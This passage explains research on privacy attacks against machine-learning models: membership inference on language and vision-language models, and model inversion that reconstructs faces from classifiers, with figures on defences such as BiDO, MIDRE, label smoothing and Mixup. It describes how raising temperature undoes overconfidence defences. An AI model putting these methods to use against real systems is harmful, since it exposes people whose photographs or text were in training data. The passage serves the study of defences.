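Temperature has done poorly as a defence for language models. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), serving a model at T = 1.1 to 1.2 lowered an attack's AUC only from 0.850 to 0.831. The attack compares the relative order of losses within short stretches of text, and mild flattening left most of that order intact. Temperature can also help an attacker when a service lets users set it, as many do. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*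 (2025) found that as temperature rises, a model's answers diverge from the correct ones faster for training examples than for others, so an attacker can ask the same question at several temperatures and compare the answers.

### Model inversion

Model inversion usually produces a typical member of a class rather than a particular training example. When Shokri and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 network, the images were unrecognisable, because an average of many different trucks doesn't look like any truck. In face recognition, however, each class is one person, so even an average can be a recognisable portrait.

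Modern attacks add a generator, a network trained on public photographs to turn a list of numbers, z, into a realistic face. The attacker searches for the z whose face the target classifier most confidently assigns to the chosen person. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies PPA, an attack that needs the classifier's parameters and works in three stages.

1. Generate many random faces and keep those with the highest confidence for the target person.
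2. Adjust z for each of these faces step by step to bring the classifier's output closer to the target.
3. Keep the results whose confidence stays highest when the image is slightly cropped or otherwise changed.

A separate face recognition network then checks how many of the reconstructions it identifies as the target person. This share is the attack accuracy.

The attack starts with random faces of people who are not in the classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier gives these faces low confidence, which rises as a face comes to resemble the target. Zhang and colleagues found that three existing defences disrupt this pattern in a ResNet-152 trained on 530 people. BiDO reduces how closely the network's internal features depend on its input, MIDRE blanks out random patches of the training images, and negative label smoothing pushes training labels beyond full certainty.

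| Training method | Accuracy on new photographs | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.39% | 0.42 | 85.93% |
| BiDO | 92.54% | 0.60 | 49.40% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 0.88 | 23.33% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 0.90 | 16.00% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained eight versions of each defence at different strengths. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers resisted the attack better, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. In the individual attacks they traced, confidence in the target soon rose to nearly 1 while the reconstructed face was still far from the real person's. The gradient then shrank, and the search stalled at the wrong face.

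### Why flattening helps the attacker

If overconfidence protects these networks, reducing it should make the attack work again. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the networks' temperature.

| Network | Change in temperature | Average confidence on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | raised from 4 to 35 | 0.90 → 0.37 | 29% → 84% |
| Ordinary | lowered below 1 | 0.38 → 0.94 | 90% → 56% |

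For the defended network, the share of reconstructions with the target among the five likeliest people rose from 38% to 99%.

A simplified system that recognises two people shows why. Suppose the target's logit leads by 20 for a stranger who slightly resembles them, and by 60 for the target's real face. At T = 1, both confidences round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attacker has no reason to prefer the real face. At T = 20, the leads shrink to 1 and 3, and the confidences become 0.73 and 0.95, so the attacker can see that the real face scores higher.

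Saturation near 1 obstructs both adversarial example attacks, which try to lower confidence, and model inversion attacks, which try to raise it. This is why sharpening protected the text classifiers and also the ordinary face classifier here. The text attackers, however, had to work with the scores they received. An attacker who has the parameters can divide the logits by 35 as easily as the researchers did, and the recovery to 84% suggests that the defended network still contained most of the information about the target's face.

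How the temperature affects the attack is less clear. According to Zhang and colleagues, PPA uses confidence scores in its first and third stages but normalised logits in the second. If normalising means dividing the logits by their overall size, the temperature cancels out in the second stage. Flattening would then work by improving the choice of faces in the first and third stages, and the shrinking gradient would need a separate explanation. The experiment doesn't measure the stages separately.

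It is also not entirely clear which network the reported figures describe. Zhang and colleagues write that they flattened all three defended networks, but they give only one series of results. That series starts at 29%, close to the 30.69% they report separately for a DenseNet-121 trained with negative label smoothing, so it may describe that network alone. Their introduction, however, gives the starting point as 24%.

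Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. At T = 35, the defended network was slightly less confident about strangers than the ordinary one, yet the attack did 6 points worse against it. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, lowered confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.40% to 52.39%. A defence called TL held attack accuracy to 25.89% with a confidence of 0.48, close to the ordinary network's. The study tested only attacks with access to the parameters, so it doesn't show how temperature affects an attacker who can only send queries.

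### The cost in face recognition

A face recognition system often has to process faces of people who aren't on its list. It usually rejects a face if the network's confidence is below a threshold, but this fails when the network matches a stranger to someone on the list with very high confidence. If the list is a police watchlist, the result is a false alarm about an innocent person.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of known faces, the ordinary network wrongly accepted 19.44% of strangers. BiDO accepted 23.00%, MIDRE 27.80% and negative label smoothing 97.55%. The last figure depends heavily on the threshold. Across all thresholds, the network trained with negative label smoothing separated known faces from strangers about as well as the ordinary one (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.934). A stricter threshold would therefore reject many more strangers, but also more people the network should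 recognise.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different training method, Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels in the same proportions. On the ResNet-152, it cut attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% and lowered average confidence on photographs of people outside the training data from 0.42 to 0.27. It also reduced the model's own accuracy by 1.75 points. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection.

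A network trained with Mixup also gives the attack smaller gradients than an ordinary network does. Small gradients were a warning sign in defensive distillation, where a modified attack recovered them. The temperature experiment covered only the older defences and the ordinary network. The published results for Mixup come from two standard attacks that were not adapted to it.
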